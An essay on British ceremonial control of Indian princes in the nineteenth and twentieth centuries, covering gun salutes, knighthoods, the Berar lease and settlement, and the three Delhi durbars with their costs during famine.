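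Return visits caused particular trouble because the person who called first acknowledged the other as his superior. In 1875, before the Prince of Wales toured India, the Viceroy insisted that the Prince could not enter Hyderabad unless the Nizam first went to pay his respects. The Nizam was a child, and his minister, Salar Jung, said the boy was too ill to travel to Bombay. The Resident doubted this, and the quarrel became so bitter that Salar Jung published the letters in the newspapers. Eventually a group of nobles went to Bombay on the Nizam's behalf, and the government formally cleared him of disrespect.

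Returning the visits could be hard work for the Viceroy too. According to a March 1878 account in Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, Lytton had two days at Delhi to exchange calls with more than two hundred princes and nobles. Sindhia had to wait an hour by accident. He was unwell that day and looked annoyed, though he was perfectly courteous. The next day he explained why, and Lytton accepted the explanation. Both sides watched these meetings closely enough that a prince's expression needed explaining and came up in the House of Commons a year later.

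Over time the rules moved in favour of the British. In 1873 the Gaekwar proposed to seat the visiting Governor of Bombay on his left instead of his right, and the Government of India sternly reprimanded him. The following year, officials told him that British soldiers would no longer parade whenever he left Baroda or came back. They explained that standing in the sun was bad for the troops and that a rule of 1841 allowed such escorts only on state occasions.

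The Nizam of Hyderabad had the highest salute in India, but he could not decide whether people sat or stood in his own durbar. In 1894 his court had to stand, for the first time, while an official read out a letter from the Viceroy. The Nizam pointed out that the Residency's own files showed no such custom and asked for it to be dropped. The Resident's assistant replied that ceremonial matters were trivial in one way but had an importance of their own. Having no earlier precedent to cite, he argued that there was no reason to give up a practice once people had adopted it.

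### Guns and precedence

Precedence, the order in which rulers ranked at a gathering, was officially separate from the salute, so one prince could outrank another who had more guns. McLeod, in *The English Honours System in Princely India, 1925–1947* (1994), takes this rule from C. L. Tupper's government handbook of 1893. The two orders usually matched, because both depended on such things as the size and history of the state, and McLeod adds that rulers and British officials often assumed that the salute determined precedence.

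A state's gun salute and its rank among its neighbours could differ because local precedence was often older than the British scale, and a rise of two guns did not change it. In Rajputana in the 1870s, Kishangarh ranked above Bharatpur but had a salute of only fifteen guns. In 1947 Kishangarh still had fifteen, and Bharatpur had seventeen.

Udaipur was the most important case. Walter considered its Maharana the first of all the Rajput rulers and wrote that Hindus everywhere held him in the greatest esteem for his ancient lineage. The British gave him a smaller salute than the Gaekwar of Baroda, whose dynasty was much younger, but they could not make Hindus revere the Gaekwar more. British control of the princes' status was therefore incomplete, and it was weakest where a ruler's standing rested on descent and religion.

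Princes may also have wanted more guns in their salutes to protect themselves from British interference. Codell reports their complaint that the government interfered more in the administration and finances of rulers with fewer guns. The pattern was probably real, since small states had few guns and often had British-appointed officers helping to govern them. But the states' small size would explain both, and a larger salute would not have removed the officers. Still, a ruler who believed that guns protected him had a good reason to want them even if he cared nothing for show. His eagerness would then be a sign that he wanted control, the opposite of what Salisbury took it to mean.

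## Knighthoods, titles and the exchange over Berar

A gun salute mostly reflected the size and history of a state, whereas a knighthood, in principle, rewarded the ruler himself. The Crown began to knight Indian rulers in 1861. It also tried to control the words they used about themselves, such as "king" and "throne". The British gave up almost nothing by granting knighthoods and titles, so it matters what the princes would give up in return. The best test is Berar, a cotton-growing province that passed from Hyderabad to British administration in 1853. The British repeatedly offered the Nizams and their ministers other things when they tried to get it back.

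### The Star of India

Queen Victoria founded the Order of the Star of India three years after the Crown took over from the East India Company. She proclaimed that the order would commemorate her decision to govern India herself and let her reward "conspicuous merit and loyalty". The recent revolt of 1857 had made loyalty an obvious concern.

At first the order had a single class, with room for twenty-five knights, and the Viceroy was its Grand Master. Nine of the nineteen original members were Indians. Eight were ruling princes, including the Nizam, Sindhia of Gwalior, Holkar of Indore and the Begum of Bhopal, who became a knight because the order had no dames. The ninth was Duleep Singh, who had been the boy king of the Punjab until the Company annexed it in 1849. His knighthood evidently did not reconcile him to losing his kingdom. In 1886, after twenty-five years as a knight, he renounced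 his allegiance to the Queen, and he then went to Russia to seek help in regaining the Punjab.

According to Keen, the Star of India immediately became the honour people most wanted from the Viceroy. But the order had only twenty-five places, too few for everyone the government wanted to reward, so the government added two lower classes in 1866. By 1877 the order had several hundred members.

| Order and date | Knights Grand Commander | Knights Commander | Companions |
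|---|---|---|---|
| Star of India, 1861 | One class of 25 knights | – | – |
| Star of India, 1866 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Indian Empire, 1887 | 25 | 50 | No limit |
| Indian Empire, 1911 | 40 | 120 | 40 new members a year |

Most places in the order went to the British. Keen reports that up to 1875 it had thirty-eight British knights and thirteen Indian ones, and sixty-nine British companions and thirty-one Indian ones. Lord Northbrook, then Viceroy, proposed a fixed ratio of two British members to one Indian in the two lower classes.

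The mixed membership had some value for the princes. The historian David Cannadine, whom Keen quotes, points out that rulers and British governors posed for their portraits in the same mantle, star and collar. A Maharaja could belong to a higher class of the order than the Resident who lectured him about his finances. But both men had received the honour from the Queen, and neither could award it.

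### Crosses, portraits and the return of the insignia

The insignia of the Star of India omitted the cross used by most British orders, out of consideration for its Hindu, Muslim and Sikh members. Its collar combined lotuses, roses and palm branches around an imperial crown, and its motto, "Heaven's Light Our Guide", could suit almost any religion. For the same reason, members of the highest class were called Knights Grand Commander instead of the usual Knights Grand Cross. As McLeod notes in *The English Honours System in Princely India, 1925–1947*, the Crown made no such allowance in the Royal Victorian Order or the Order of the British Empire, so a Hindu or Muslim ruler in the top class of either became a Knight Grand Cross.

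The designers were less careful about Muslim objections to images. The badge carried a portrait of the Queen, and Keen, following Bernard Cohn, writes that wearing a human likeness was anathema to Muslims. Yet the first group of knights included the Nizam, the Nawab of Rampur and the Begum of Bhopal, all Muslims. They may have disliked the portrait but accepted it because a ruler could hardly turn down the Queen's order without seeming disloyal.

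The investiture was a European ceremony. An official read out the warrant, and the new knight knelt before the Queen's representative to receive his insignia. At Calcutta in 1870, the crimson carpet in front of the dais had the lion and unicorn of the royal arms worked in gold.

New members also had to sign a bond promising that their heirs would return the insignia. A family could keep a khilat in its treasure room and bring it out on sacred occasions, but the Star of India went back to the government when its holder died. Keen, again following Cohn, thinks this made the contractual side of the honour painfully clear to Indians. The rule applied to British members too, so it was hardly a special insult. But it meant that, as with a personal salute, the next ruler had to earn the honour again.

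### The Order of the Indian Empire

In 1878 Queen Victoria founded a second and less exclusive order, the Order of the Indian Empire. It began with a single class of companions, and by 1887 it had the same three classes as the Star of India. It had no crosses either, and its collar was made of gold elephants, peacocks and Indian roses. Rulers of the most important states usually entered the highest class of the Star of India, while lesser rulers received the Indian Empire. In 1931, for example, according to a file title in the British Library catalogue, the Maharana of Udaipur was due to receive the Star of India and the Maharaja of Ratlam the Indian Empire. Many officials also received the junior order, so a ruler could find it a little beneath him, as one Maharana of Udaipur did.

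### How a ruler got onto the honours list

After George V came to the throne in 1910, the Crown distributed knighthoods and other honours twice a year, at New Year and on the King's birthday in June. McLeod follows the process in the Western India States Agency, which the British set up in 1924 to deal with the states in and around Kathiawar. Forty-one of these states were important enough to be represented in the Chamber of Princes, and almost four hundred others were tiny.

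The Resident started the process by sending his recommendations to the Viceroy's private secretary, generally in February or March for the June list and in August for the New Year list. The Political Department, which handled relations with the states, gave its views, and until 1937 provincial governments vetted the names of rulers in their charge. The Viceroy then sent his choices to London for the King's approval. Rulers had no formal part in this, but many made their wishes known to the Resident.

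McLeod refers to "final nominations" for four rulers in western India between 1929 and 1936, which implies that residents sometimes had to put forward the same man more than once. The honours files also dealt with local politics, such as a dispute over pilgrimages in a letter of October 1929.

The official reasons for an honour varied. In 1870 the Viceroy recommended the prime minister of Jaipur for an honour, citing his state's progress, public works and good order. In 1879 the rulers of Jind and Nabha, two Sikh states in the Punjab, were recognised for the quality of the troops they had sent to fight for the British. Charity could also help. The files for 1939 include a letter about the Maharaja of Morvi's gift to an anti-tuberculosis fund, and he received his second knighthood that year.

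But some rulers became knights mainly because they ruled large states. McLeod believes this explains the awards to Palanpur, Nawanagar and Bhavnagar in the 1930s, and that the Political Department itself proposed the first two. Keen likewise says the Maharajas of Mysore could expect the Star of India in every generation. A ruler who expects an honour anyway has little reason to behave differently, although he might well take offence if it did not come. Knighthoods were probably better incentives for rulers of middling states, who could not count on them.

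A bad reputation could count against a ruler, but not always decisively. Lord Lansdowne, the Viceroy, warned the Queen in 1893 that the princes watched the awards closely and noticed when an undeserving man got one. Four years later she recommended the Raja of Kapurthala for an award, though the minister responsible for India considered him a dissipated spendthrift. She argued that "knighted European sovereigns and princes are not always of spotless reputation."

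An honour also had to suit a prince's rank. In 1924, when officials were considering an honour for the Nawab of Dujana, a minor ruler in the Punjab, they had to ask whether a ruling prince could properly be a Knight Bachelor, the basic kind of British knight who belongs to no order. The British never gave Indian rulers the lowest grades of the Royal Victorian Order and the Order of the British Empire, because an honour that low would have been an insult.

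Officials could also give a ruler a knighthood in place of something he had wanted more. The rulers of Wankaner, Palitana and Jasdan all asked for salutes or other distinctions, and McLeod lists the honours they got instead, in 1936, 1939 and 1947. Officials probably preferred this because a higher salute for one state would have brought claims from its neighbours, whereas a knighthood left the order of the states unchanged.

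Harper (2014), in *Orders of Merit?*, a history of British honours since 1917, argues that the state used them in the empire to secure loyalty in exchange for distinction. The western Indian awards fit this only in part. A gift to a hospital fund or a regiment for a frontier war looks like something given in exchange for an honour, but the size of Nawanagar does not. Harper also quotes a conversation from March 1918 in which Lord Curzon, the former Viceroy, and other politicians discussed calls for a more open honours system. "Why are any of us made anything?" Curzon asked. "It is very difficult to say." Few people knew the system better, so he was probably being evasive. Still, the vagueness was useful in India, because rulers who did not know exactly what earned a knighthood had reason to stay on good terms with the Resident.

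### The words that princes could not use

While the Crown was making princes knights, its officials insisted that they were not kings. Tupper held in his 1893 handbook that they were "chiefs", and cited as a warning the small southern state of Pudukkottai, where the chief minister had been reprimanded for calling his Raja a "royal person". Keen writes that officials opposed the words "royal", "king" and "kingdom" for decades. The ban on "throne" covered even the gadi, the cushion on which a ruler sat on formal occasions. Around the time of Curzon's campaign against royal trappings, political officers in several regions were told that "prince" was also incorrect in official documents.

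Officials mainly feared that a ruler would come to think of himself as the Queen's equal, a fear that Holkar's letter to her had aroused. A second "king" would also have been hard to reconcile with Maine's doctrine of a single independent sovereign. Officials worried about the Viceroy's position too, and in 1894 London discouraged the Queen from signing formal letters to princes because they should deal with her only through him.

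The British were equally protective of their orders of knighthood. In 1885 the Nizam wanted to found an order of his own and give out decorations. The Viceroy, Lord Dufferin, admitted that he had no good legal objection, because Indian rulers had always granted titles to their subjects. He wrote that he could not claim the Empress was "the sole fountain of honour". He therefore distinguished purely Indian ornaments, which were acceptable, from anything that copied the insignia of a Western order. In 1901 the Raja of Kapurthala learned that the government would not recognise any of his decorations that resembled British ones. Curzon complained that the Raja had never been the same since he talked with the Tsar and the German Emperor, and that he now called himself a Maharaja although he was "only a Raja, and a very small one at that".

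A similar compromise applied when the Nizam gave a title to Captain John Clerk, the Englishman who supervised his education. Much like a local salute, the title could be used inside Hyderabad, but the Resident and other British officers were not to call Clerk by it.

The rules were not very stable, however. Officials had objected to the word "prince" early in the century, yet in 1921 the Crown opened a Chamber of Princes. The British could give way on wording when they wanted to, and over Berar they eventually gave way a good deal.

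### How the Nizam lost Berar

In 1853 the Nizam owed the East India Company money for troops it kept in Hyderabad. Under a new treaty, the Company agreed to maintain at least 5,000 infantry, 2,000 cavalry and four batteries of field guns. To pay for them, the Nizam assigned it districts with an estimated gross revenue of Rs 5 million a year. Berar, the most valuable part of this territory, had nearly 2.7 million people in 1881, more than most princely states.

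Legally, he had put the districts in trust. They remained under his sovereignty, while the British governed them and spent the revenue on the troops. According to *Mahbub Ali Pasha and Berar*, a pro-Nizam article in the Hyderabad newspaper The Siasat Daily, the treaty required the British to give accounts and hand over any surplus, but they seldom did.

Hyderabad supported the British during the revolt of 1857. In 1860 the British returned the districts of Raichur and Osmanabad and cancelled the Nizam's remaining debt, but they kept Berar. The newspaper considers this outrageous because, in its view, the revenues of Berar had already paid off the debt. Even if that is right, the assignment also covered the troops' future pay, so the British could argue that they still needed the income. The complaint about the missing surplus is harder to answer. The article dismisses "Faithful Ally", the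 British title for the Nizam, as empty.

Salar Jung, the Nizam's chief minister, tried repeatedly in the 1860s and 1870s to recover Berar. He offered to guarantee the soldiers' pay by other means, which would have removed the original reason for the assignment, but the British would not return the province. Their refusal makes it hard to believe that they were holding it only as security.

### The perpetual lease of 1902

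Curzon thought he had settled the question in 1902, when he proposed that the Nizam, Mahbub Ali Khan, lease Berar to the British permanently. The rent was fixed at 25 lakhs (Rs 2.5 million) a year, about £167,000 at the exchange rate of the time.

In August the Nizam formally accepted. According to Curzon's telegrams to London, in Qatar Digital Library's *Telegraphic Correspondence with the Secretary of State for India* (1902), the Nizam added some requests but said these were "not conditions", and left the decision to the British. He asked for favours even though the British wanted something from him, which suggests that he did not think he could bargain with them.

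The British meant to keep back part of Mahbub Ali Khan's rent until Hyderabad had repaid its loans, including one for famine relief. The payment would rise to Rs 1.7 million in about thirteen years, once the famine loan was cleared, and to the full Rs 2.5 million after twenty-nine years, in about 1931. He died in 1911, before either increase was due. Because the rent was fixed in rupees, any growth in Berar's revenue would go to the British.

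In another telegram in the Qatar Digital Library, Curzon's government predicted that people would certainly regard the agreement as favourable to the British, so it wanted to treat the Nizam's requests "with all possible liberality". It added that it had reason to think he would be "more than satisfied".

The Nizam did get one change to the text. The first clause of the agreement signed on 5 November described him as the ruler "whose sovereignty over the Assigned Districts is reaffirmed". Curzon called this a slight alteration and told London that he had made it at the Nizam's special request. The Nizam could also fly his flag in Berar and have a salute fired there every year on his birthday. On 1 January 1903, he became a Knight Grand Cross of the Order of the Bath, a senior British order. People joked that his new initials, G.C.B., stood for "Gave Curzon Berar".

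The joke is unfair to the Nizam because it implies that he traded a province for a ribbon. He did not control Berar, which the British had governed for almost fifty years and plainly did not intend to leave. He gave up his claim to have it back, along with a surplus he rarely received, and in return he got a fixed income as well as the honours. A ruler who cared nothing for flags or knighthoods might have signed the same agreement for the money. The 1902 agreement is therefore not proof that an Indian prince would trade land for titles.

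### Exalted Highness

The next Nizam, Osman Ali Khan, succeeded in 1911 and supported Britain in the First World War with money, troops and his influence among Muslims. He already had the full twenty-one-gun salute, so the British had to find another reward. In 1918 they gave him the style "His Exalted Highness", which no other Indian ruler had. It placed him above every ordinary Highness but avoided the word "Royal".

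Even this unique title did not make up for lost territory, and within a few years the Nizam was asking for Berar back. He argued the case as one government dealing with another. In 1926 Lord Reading, the Viceroy, refused him in the letter that denied any Indian ruler's right to negotiate with Britain as an equal. The Nizam had evidently taken his new rank more seriously than the British had. The title may even have encouraged him, since the Crown had just set him above all the other princes and he had some excuse for expecting it to treat him differently.

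### The settlement of 1936

*Subsidiary Alliance* (2025), a blog history of the dispute, attributes what happened next to the growth of the Congress-led independence movement. Five years after the refusal, the new Viceroy, Lord Willingdon, wanted the princes' support against Congress, and the Nizam saw a chance to raise Berar again. The explanation is plausible, because the British also needed the princes to agree to a planned federation of British India and the princely states.

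The Government of India Act of 1935 stated that Berar was under the Nizam's sovereignty. It also provided for an agreement to govern Berar and the neighbouring Central Provinces together as a single British province. The British and the Nizam completed it in 1936. The Nizam became "Nizam of Hyderabad and Berar", and his eldest son became "His Highness the Prince of Berar". On ceremonial occasions the Nizam's flag would fly beside the British one on public buildings in Berar. He kept receiving his rent, and the British would consult him when appointing the province's Governor. The blog dates the Nizam's new title to 1941, but the British Library's catalogue entry for an official file of 1935, *Recognition of the designation "Nizam of Hyderabad and Berar"*, groups it with his son's.

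The Nizam had asked for the province. The right to be consulted gave him a little influence, though the British still appointed the Governor, who worked for them. Otherwise he received only names, flags and the money he was already getting.

The names were nevertheless a remarkable concession by earlier British standards. In the 1902 letter complaining about royal crowns on writing paper, Curzon also objected to princes who called a son "the Prince, or the Heir-Apparent, or His Highness". The 1935 file used all three for the Nizam's son. In 1894 officials had not wanted Queen Victoria to sign formal letters to princes, but in October 1936 Edward VIII wrote to the Nizam recognising his sovereignty over Berar, and the British then published the correspondence. They still held Berar, but had given up most of the restrictions on royal language that Tupper and Curzon had established.

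The British got little of the loyalty they wanted in return. The Nizam had still not agreed to join the federation in 1939, when the outbreak of war ended the plan. He did support Britain in that war, but he had also supported it in the previous one, before he had any of these titles and while he had a serious grievance over Berar.

Formal sovereignty over Berar was of practical use to both Nizams, although neither governed it. Because Mahbub Ali Khan had insisted on wording that recognised his sovereignty in 1902, his son could argue that Berar was still his and that the British were only tenants. Harper observes that people across the empire used the symbolism of honours to make political claims on the state. The Nizams used the language of sovereignty in much the same way, and it preserved their claim to Berar for another generation.

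## The Delhi durbars of 1877, 1903 and 1911

The British negotiated with the Nizams over Berar largely by letter, but at Delhi they honoured dozens of princes at a time in public. They called India's rulers to a plain north of the old Mughal capital three times, to hear heralds proclaim Victoria Empress in 1877, Edward VII Emperor in 1903 and George V Emperor in 1911. According to Codell, who draws on the historian Alan Trevithick's 1990 comparison of the ceremonies, each gathering lasted two to four weeks and took months to prepare. All three combined an Indian durbar, an English coronation and a procession, but each viceroy arranged these elements differently and gave the princes a different role.

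### A new title for the Queen

People had proposed an imperial title for Queen Victoria in India ever since the revolt of 1857. The Victorian Web's *The Imperial Assembly at Delhi*, following Benjamin Disraeli's biographer Robert Blake, says that Disraeli, the prime minister, approved of the idea but would have preferred to wait. He gave way in 1876 because the Queen had set her heart on it. Another reason was that Russia, which had an emperor, was advancing through Central Asia. Blake thinks the title was basically an answer to the threat of Russian invasion or subversion in India.

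The Royal Titles Bill had a difficult passage through Parliament. Disraeli forgot to give the opposition the warning that convention required. He also failed to warn the Prince of Wales, who learned from the newspapers on his way home from India that he would one day be an emperor. Many politicians and journalists disliked the word because it reminded them of Germany and Russia. Victoria had wanted to be "Empress of Great Britain, Ireland and India", but as *The Royal Titles Act and India* (1968) shows, Disraeli persuaded her to leave out Britain and Ireland to avoid a quarrel. The title had therefore not begun as a message to Indians. It surprised the Government of India, which thought of a political use for it only while preparing to proclaim it.

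Officials also had to choose an Indian form of the title. They had long used *padishah*, also the Mughal emperor's title, in dealing with Persia, but they chose Kaiser-i-Hind because its historical associations were less partisan.

### What Lytton wanted and what London allowed

Lord Lytton, the new Viceroy, decided that proclaiming Victoria Empress of India could strengthen his government by creating a new understanding with the princes. In May 1876 he wrote to Salisbury in London that Indians adored a "bit of bunting". He also thought the title placed Victoria's authority on the "ancient throne of the Moguls", which made Delhi the obvious place to announce it. Salisbury agreed that the princes mattered, and told Disraeli that they were the only Indians over whom the British could "hope to establish any useful influence".

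Lytton proposed new institutions as well as decoration, though his remark about bunting suggests he thought decoration would be enough. He wanted an Indian peerage, an official register of nobles called a "libro d'oro" after the golden book of the Venetian aristocracy, and an Indian privy council that included leading princes. London rejected the peerage and did not accept the register. Instead of seats on a privy council, some princes received the title "Counsellor of the Empress", which came with no working council.

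The council that London refused would hardly have given the princes a real share in government. According to Bernard Cohn, Lytton meant it only to advise, and he intended the Viceroy to keep control of it. Still, it would have given the princes a regular place to discuss their common business with the government, which they did not get until the Chamber of Princes opened in 1921.

Salisbury already knew how a title could be used against the person who received it. In 1866 he had supported a plan to make Azeem Jah, who claimed to be the semi-independent Nawab of the Carnatic in south India, "Prince of Arcot". If Azeem Jah accepted, he would become the Queen's subject and lose the basis of his claim. Salisbury called the plan "an ingenious escape from a serious difficulty".

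### The assemblage of 1877

Lytton called his gathering an Imperial Assemblage and gave it a medieval European theme. He refused to use Indian decorations, although one frieze included a lotus with its English roses, Scottish thistles and Irish shamrocks. John Lockwood Kipling, Rudyard's father, designed uniforms and ornaments. Six trumpeters in medieval costume played a fanfare from Wagner's opera *Tannhäuser*. The artist Valentine Prinsep, who had come to paint the scene for the Queen, wrote in his journal that it outdid the Crystal Palace in "hideosity" (quoted by The Victorian Web).

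In an account that Fordham University has put online, a member of the organising committee described how Lytton received sixty-three ruling princes there, one at a time, over several days. Mounted officers met each prince at the entrance to the Viceroy's camp and led him up its main street while guns fired his salute. In the durbar tent the Foreign Secretary presented him to Lytton, who seated the prince on his right, below a full-length portrait of the Queen.

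Highland soldiers then carried in a satin banner embroidered with the prince's coat of arms, with an imperial crown above it. Lytton led the prince to the banner and told him it was a personal gift from the Queen. He hoped the prince would never unfurl it without remembering the close union between the English throne and his own "loyal and princely house". Finally, Lytton hung a gold medal showing the Queen's head round the prince's neck.

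Robert Taylor, a Bengal civil servant and amateur heraldist, designed the coats of arms, eighty in all. Each prince therefore went home with an emblem of his ancient dynasty that a British official had recently invented, placed beneath a crown that was not his own. The princes could keep their gifts, and Lytton asked them to preserve the medal as a family heirloom. This made it closer to the old khilat than to the insignia of the Star of India, which a prince's heirs had to return.

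Neetha Rani (2015), in *Rituals of Empire*, a thesis on the three durbars, argues that the British avoided giving princes uniform symbols because these might have encouraged solidarity among them. The argument holds for gun salutes, but the gifts of 1877 are hard to reconcile with it, since every prince in the organiser's account received the same kind of banner and the same medal.

A prince had to do much less at the ceremony on 1 January than at his private reception. He sat under his banner in a semicircular pavilion eight hundred feet long, facing the Viceroy's throne. Officials mixed the princes and senior British officials as much as possible to avoid arguments over precedence, after years of writing rules about where a prince could stand on a carpet. Codell points out that the princes sat where their own subjects would have been at a traditional durbar.

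At noon Lytton took his seat on the throne in the robes of Grand Master of the Star of India. The chief herald read the proclamation and artillery fired 101 salvos. Long lines of troops then fired in succession, frightening the elephants, which ran off and scattered the crowd.

Some of the princes spoke after Lytton's address. Sindhia gave the new Empress the Mughal title "Shah in Shah Padishah". Salar Jung offered congratulations on behalf of the young Nizam. The rulers of Udaipur and Jaipur asked for a loyal telegram to be sent to the Queen. The Maharaja of Kashmir said he would now consider himself secure under her protection, which suggests he valued the assemblage at least partly as a guarantee of his throne.

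Codell writes that the princes presented gifts and bowed to Lytton in front of the Queen's portrait, but the organiser does not describe them coming forward one by one to pay homage on the day. British ministers had long been nervous about homage. In 1858 Lord Stanley, then responsible for India, told Canning that requiring it from the ruling princes would be desirable but premature, and was likely to provoke resistance.

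Lytton gave the Queen a glowing account of the princes' reactions. He reported that Holkar of Indore had compared India to a heap of stones that had at last become a house, with every stone "in the right place". Lytton had good reason to pass on praise for his own project, and according to other reports the great chiefs went home annoyed about their salutes. Hansard records that Lord George Hamilton admitted in the Commons that there had been fewer honours than people who wanted them, and said some disappointment was unavoidable.

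The assemblage also gave other Indians a chance to meet. Lytton accepted an address from Indian journalists, and newspapers and new political associations used the occasion to call for more power for the princes and changes to the civil service examinations. In 1878, however, Lytton's government passed an act to censor newspapers in Indian languages.

### Curzon puts the princes in the procession

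Lord Curzon wanted his durbar to look both modern and Indian. His architect, Swinton Jacob, copied Mughal buildings at Agra and Delhi in iron and wood painted white to look like marble. Curzon replaced Jacob's blue-and-white striped canvas with fabric of "Saracenic" design, organised a huge exhibition of Indian crafts and fitted the halls of the Mughal fort with electric light.

Curzon also gave the princes a larger part in the ceremony. Lytton had left them out of his official procession through Delhi in 1877, although the organiser remembered their retinues, with armoured war-elephants, as its most splendid sight. In 1903 the princes took part. At the proclamation Curzon sat among them in the amphitheatre instead of apart from them. Stephen Wheeler, who wrote the official history, wrote that they now came as "trusted supporters" of the government, whereas in 1877 they had come to pay "a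 reluctant homage to alien rulers". Wheeler's father, who had written the official history of the 1877 durbar, is unlikely to have described it that way.

The change was partly in presentation. Lytton's ceremony had faced the Ridge, the scene of heavy fighting in 1857, and Curzon turned the seating the other way. But British and Indian veterans who had fought for Britain in that war still opened the proceedings, marching into the arena to "See the Conquering Hero". The princes arrived after them in carriages with lancer escorts, and political officers took them to their seats. In his speech Curzon praised India's loyalty and said its future prosperity depended on the "unchallenged supremacy of the Paramount Power".

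The princes then went up to the dais one by one. Edward VII had sent his brother, the Duke of Connaught, but Curzon represented the King and presided. Dorothy Menpes wrote the commentary for *The Durbar*, an illustrated book on the event. Swarajya's *The Delhi Durbar of 1903 in the Colonial Eye* quotes her observation that some chiefs who had been to Europe walked up confidently and shook hands with both Curzon and the Duke. She also describes in the book how the Duke took the shyer ones kindly by the hand and said a few polite words to each. The Nizam went first, in very plain clothes, followed by the Gaekwar of Baroda in magnificent jewels. She adds that every man left the dais looking contented, but the princes were unlikely to show displeasure in front of thousands of people.

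Many people suspected that the homage at the 1903 durbar was really for Curzon, and some called it the "Curzonation Durbar". The joke is a little unfair, because Lytton had also stood in for an absent monarch in 1877, although Curzon did so with the King's brother beside him.

Some princes received knighthoods. *The Coronation Durbar at Delhi*, a contemporary account, describes the investitures for the two Indian orders as the largest ever held in India. Curzon also announced that for three years the government would charge the states no interest on loans it had made or guaranteed during the recent famine. Unlike a banner or medal, this saved the states money, especially those that had borrowed heavily.

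Attending was expensive. The Gaekwar tried to rent a bungalow in Delhi that normally cost Rs 50 a month, but the owner wanted Rs 60,000 for the durbar period. The Gaekwar had a carved teak palace built in Baroda, taken apart and put up again in Delhi. The Maharaja of Kashmir brought a retinue of 1,500 and held court in tents with eighty solid silver poles. The princes also had to wear finery, and Codell reports that they complained. Jewels had once expressed a ruler's authority at his own durbar, but at Delhi they showed his respect for British authority.

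### The King comes to Delhi

The 1911 durbar, held while Lord Hardinge was Viceroy, was clearly George V's own. He was the only reigning monarch to attend any of the three, and he took charge of the crowns and the protocol himself. It had no central theme like the Middle Ages in Lytton's durbar of 1877 or modernity in Curzon's of 1903.

Under the official programme, *State Entry of Their Imperial Majesties* (McMahon, 1912), the ruling chiefs were to receive the King at the Mughal fort, while representatives of British India met him separately at a pavilion on the Ridge. British Pathé's newsreel *The Great Coronation Durbar 1911* shows the Nizam, the Gaekwar and other rulers approaching the throne in turn to pay homage at the durbar on 12 December. More than a hundred maharajas were introduced to the King and Queen. Stanley had feared in 1858 that a demand for homage would provoke resistance,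 but half a century later nearly all the leading princes gave it in front of film cameras. As a concession, the government stopped charging them nazarana, a payment due when a new ruler succeeded.

The King then made two announcements that surprised almost everyone. The capital would move from Calcutta to Delhi, and the government would reverse the partition of Bengal, which Curzon had carried out in 1905. According to the Government of India's *Coronation Durbar of 1911* (1911), a collection of official papers, the government in India wrote to London about the changes on 25 August, and Lord Crewe, the Secretary of State, replied on 1 November. Officials then kept the decision secret for nearly six weeks.

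George V opened the announcement by saying that he was acting "on the advice of Our Ministers". He had the throne and the crown and received the princes' homage, but he could not have moved the capital by himself. In 1911 the Nizam probably had more personal power over his subjects than George V had over his. Neetha Rani cites David Cannadine's argument that the British monarchy's ceremonies became grander in the late nineteenth century while the monarchs withdrew from active politics.

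The two major decisions did little for the princes, despite their central place in the ceremony. The decisions mainly concerned British India, and particularly the Bengalis who had no place in the ceremony but had made the government change its mind about partition through boycotts and sometimes violence. The nationalist politician Surendranath Banerji was so pleased that he suggested that the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organisation, hold a reception for the King. Many Muslims felt betrayed, since partition had created a province in which they were the majority.

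### Size and cost

The durbars grew, although the figures are less tidy than they look because different sources counted different things.

| | 1877 | 1903 | 1911 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viceroy | Lytton | Curzon | Hardinge |
| Monarch | Victoria, absent | Edward VII, absent; sent his brother | George V, present |
| Ruling chiefs | 63; another count gives 79 | 100 | More than 100 |
| Spectators | 68,000 or 84,000 | 13,000 at the proclamation | Room for up to 250,000 |
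| Cost to the Government of India | Accounts not ready when Parliament asked | £299,000 after receipts | £560,000 for the durbar; £940,000 set aside for the whole royal visit |
| Political announcements | Victoria's new title | Interest relief on famine loans to the states | New capital; partition of Bengal reversed |

For 1877, the figure of sixty-three chiefs is better because it comes from a member of the organising committee. The count of seventy-nine comes from a much later gazetteer of Delhi, which also gives the lower estimate of spectators. For 1903, *Figures and Facts About the Durbar* (Star, Christchurch, 1903) counts only the people in the amphitheatre, so its figure of 13,000 does not mean that Curzon drew a smaller crowd than Lytton. The figure of 250,000 for 1911 measures capacity, not attendance.

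The cost of the 1903 durbar rose from a first estimate of £233,000 in March 1902 to £260,000 in the budget and finally to £299,000. The final figure was net of the government's earnings from the durbar's light railway, visitors' camps and sales of stores. According to Hansard (1911), these figures covered only the central government's spending, so they left out what the princes had spent on their camps. India paid the whole bill. When an MP asked in 1902 whether the British Treasury would contribute, the Chancellor of the Exchequer said it would not (Hansard, 1902).

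The £940,000 for 1911 included £306,700 for the military, mostly for manoeuvres and a review at Delhi. A cable in the New Zealand Herald's *The Indian Budget* (1912) put the durbar at £560,000, which is plausible as its share of the civil spending. The provinces expected to spend another £183,000, according to The Spectator (1911). Estimates above £1 million, like the one in BFI's *Delhi Durbar Dawns*, make sense if they include this provincial spending.

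Several MPs attacked the cost of the 1911 durbar. Edwin Montagu, the junior minister for India, replied that the review would be larger than in 1903 and that prices and wages had risen. According to Hansard, he also said the visit would bring extra revenue to the railways, post office and telegraphs. When another MP asked why the ceremony in India should cost more than the coronation in Britain, Montagu said he presumed each country would spend enough to pay for its own ceremony.

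### Celebrating during a famine

The timing of the 1877 durbar was hard to defend, because famine was spreading through southern India when Lytton proclaimed Victoria Empress. The famine lasted until 1878. *“Subjects,” “Liberty,” and “Equity”* (2024), an article on Bengali writers and the Queen's proclamations, cites estimates of six to nine million deaths and notes that India had exported an estimated 320,000 tons of grain in 1875, the year before the famine began. In her message to the durbar, the Queen assured her subjects that their prosperity and welfare were the "ever present aims" of the empire.

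*Famine Campaign in Southern India*, a history of the relief effort, contrasts the rejoicing at Delhi on New Year's Day with starvation in the south. It records that the Duke of Buckingham, the Governor of Madras, left for Delhi at the end of 1876. Lytton had told his organisers to spare neither trouble nor expense, because he wanted the ceremony to be worthy of a great historical event.

Cancelling the assemblage would not have covered the government's famine costs. According to Hansard, Hamilton told Parliament in June 1877 that the famine in Madras and Bombay would cost the government more than £5 million. If the assemblage cost about as much as Curzon's durbar, cancelling it would have saved roughly 6 per cent of that sum. The better criticism is that the government was attending to banners and trumpets during a famine, and had called the Governor of Madras away from his province when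 it needed him most.

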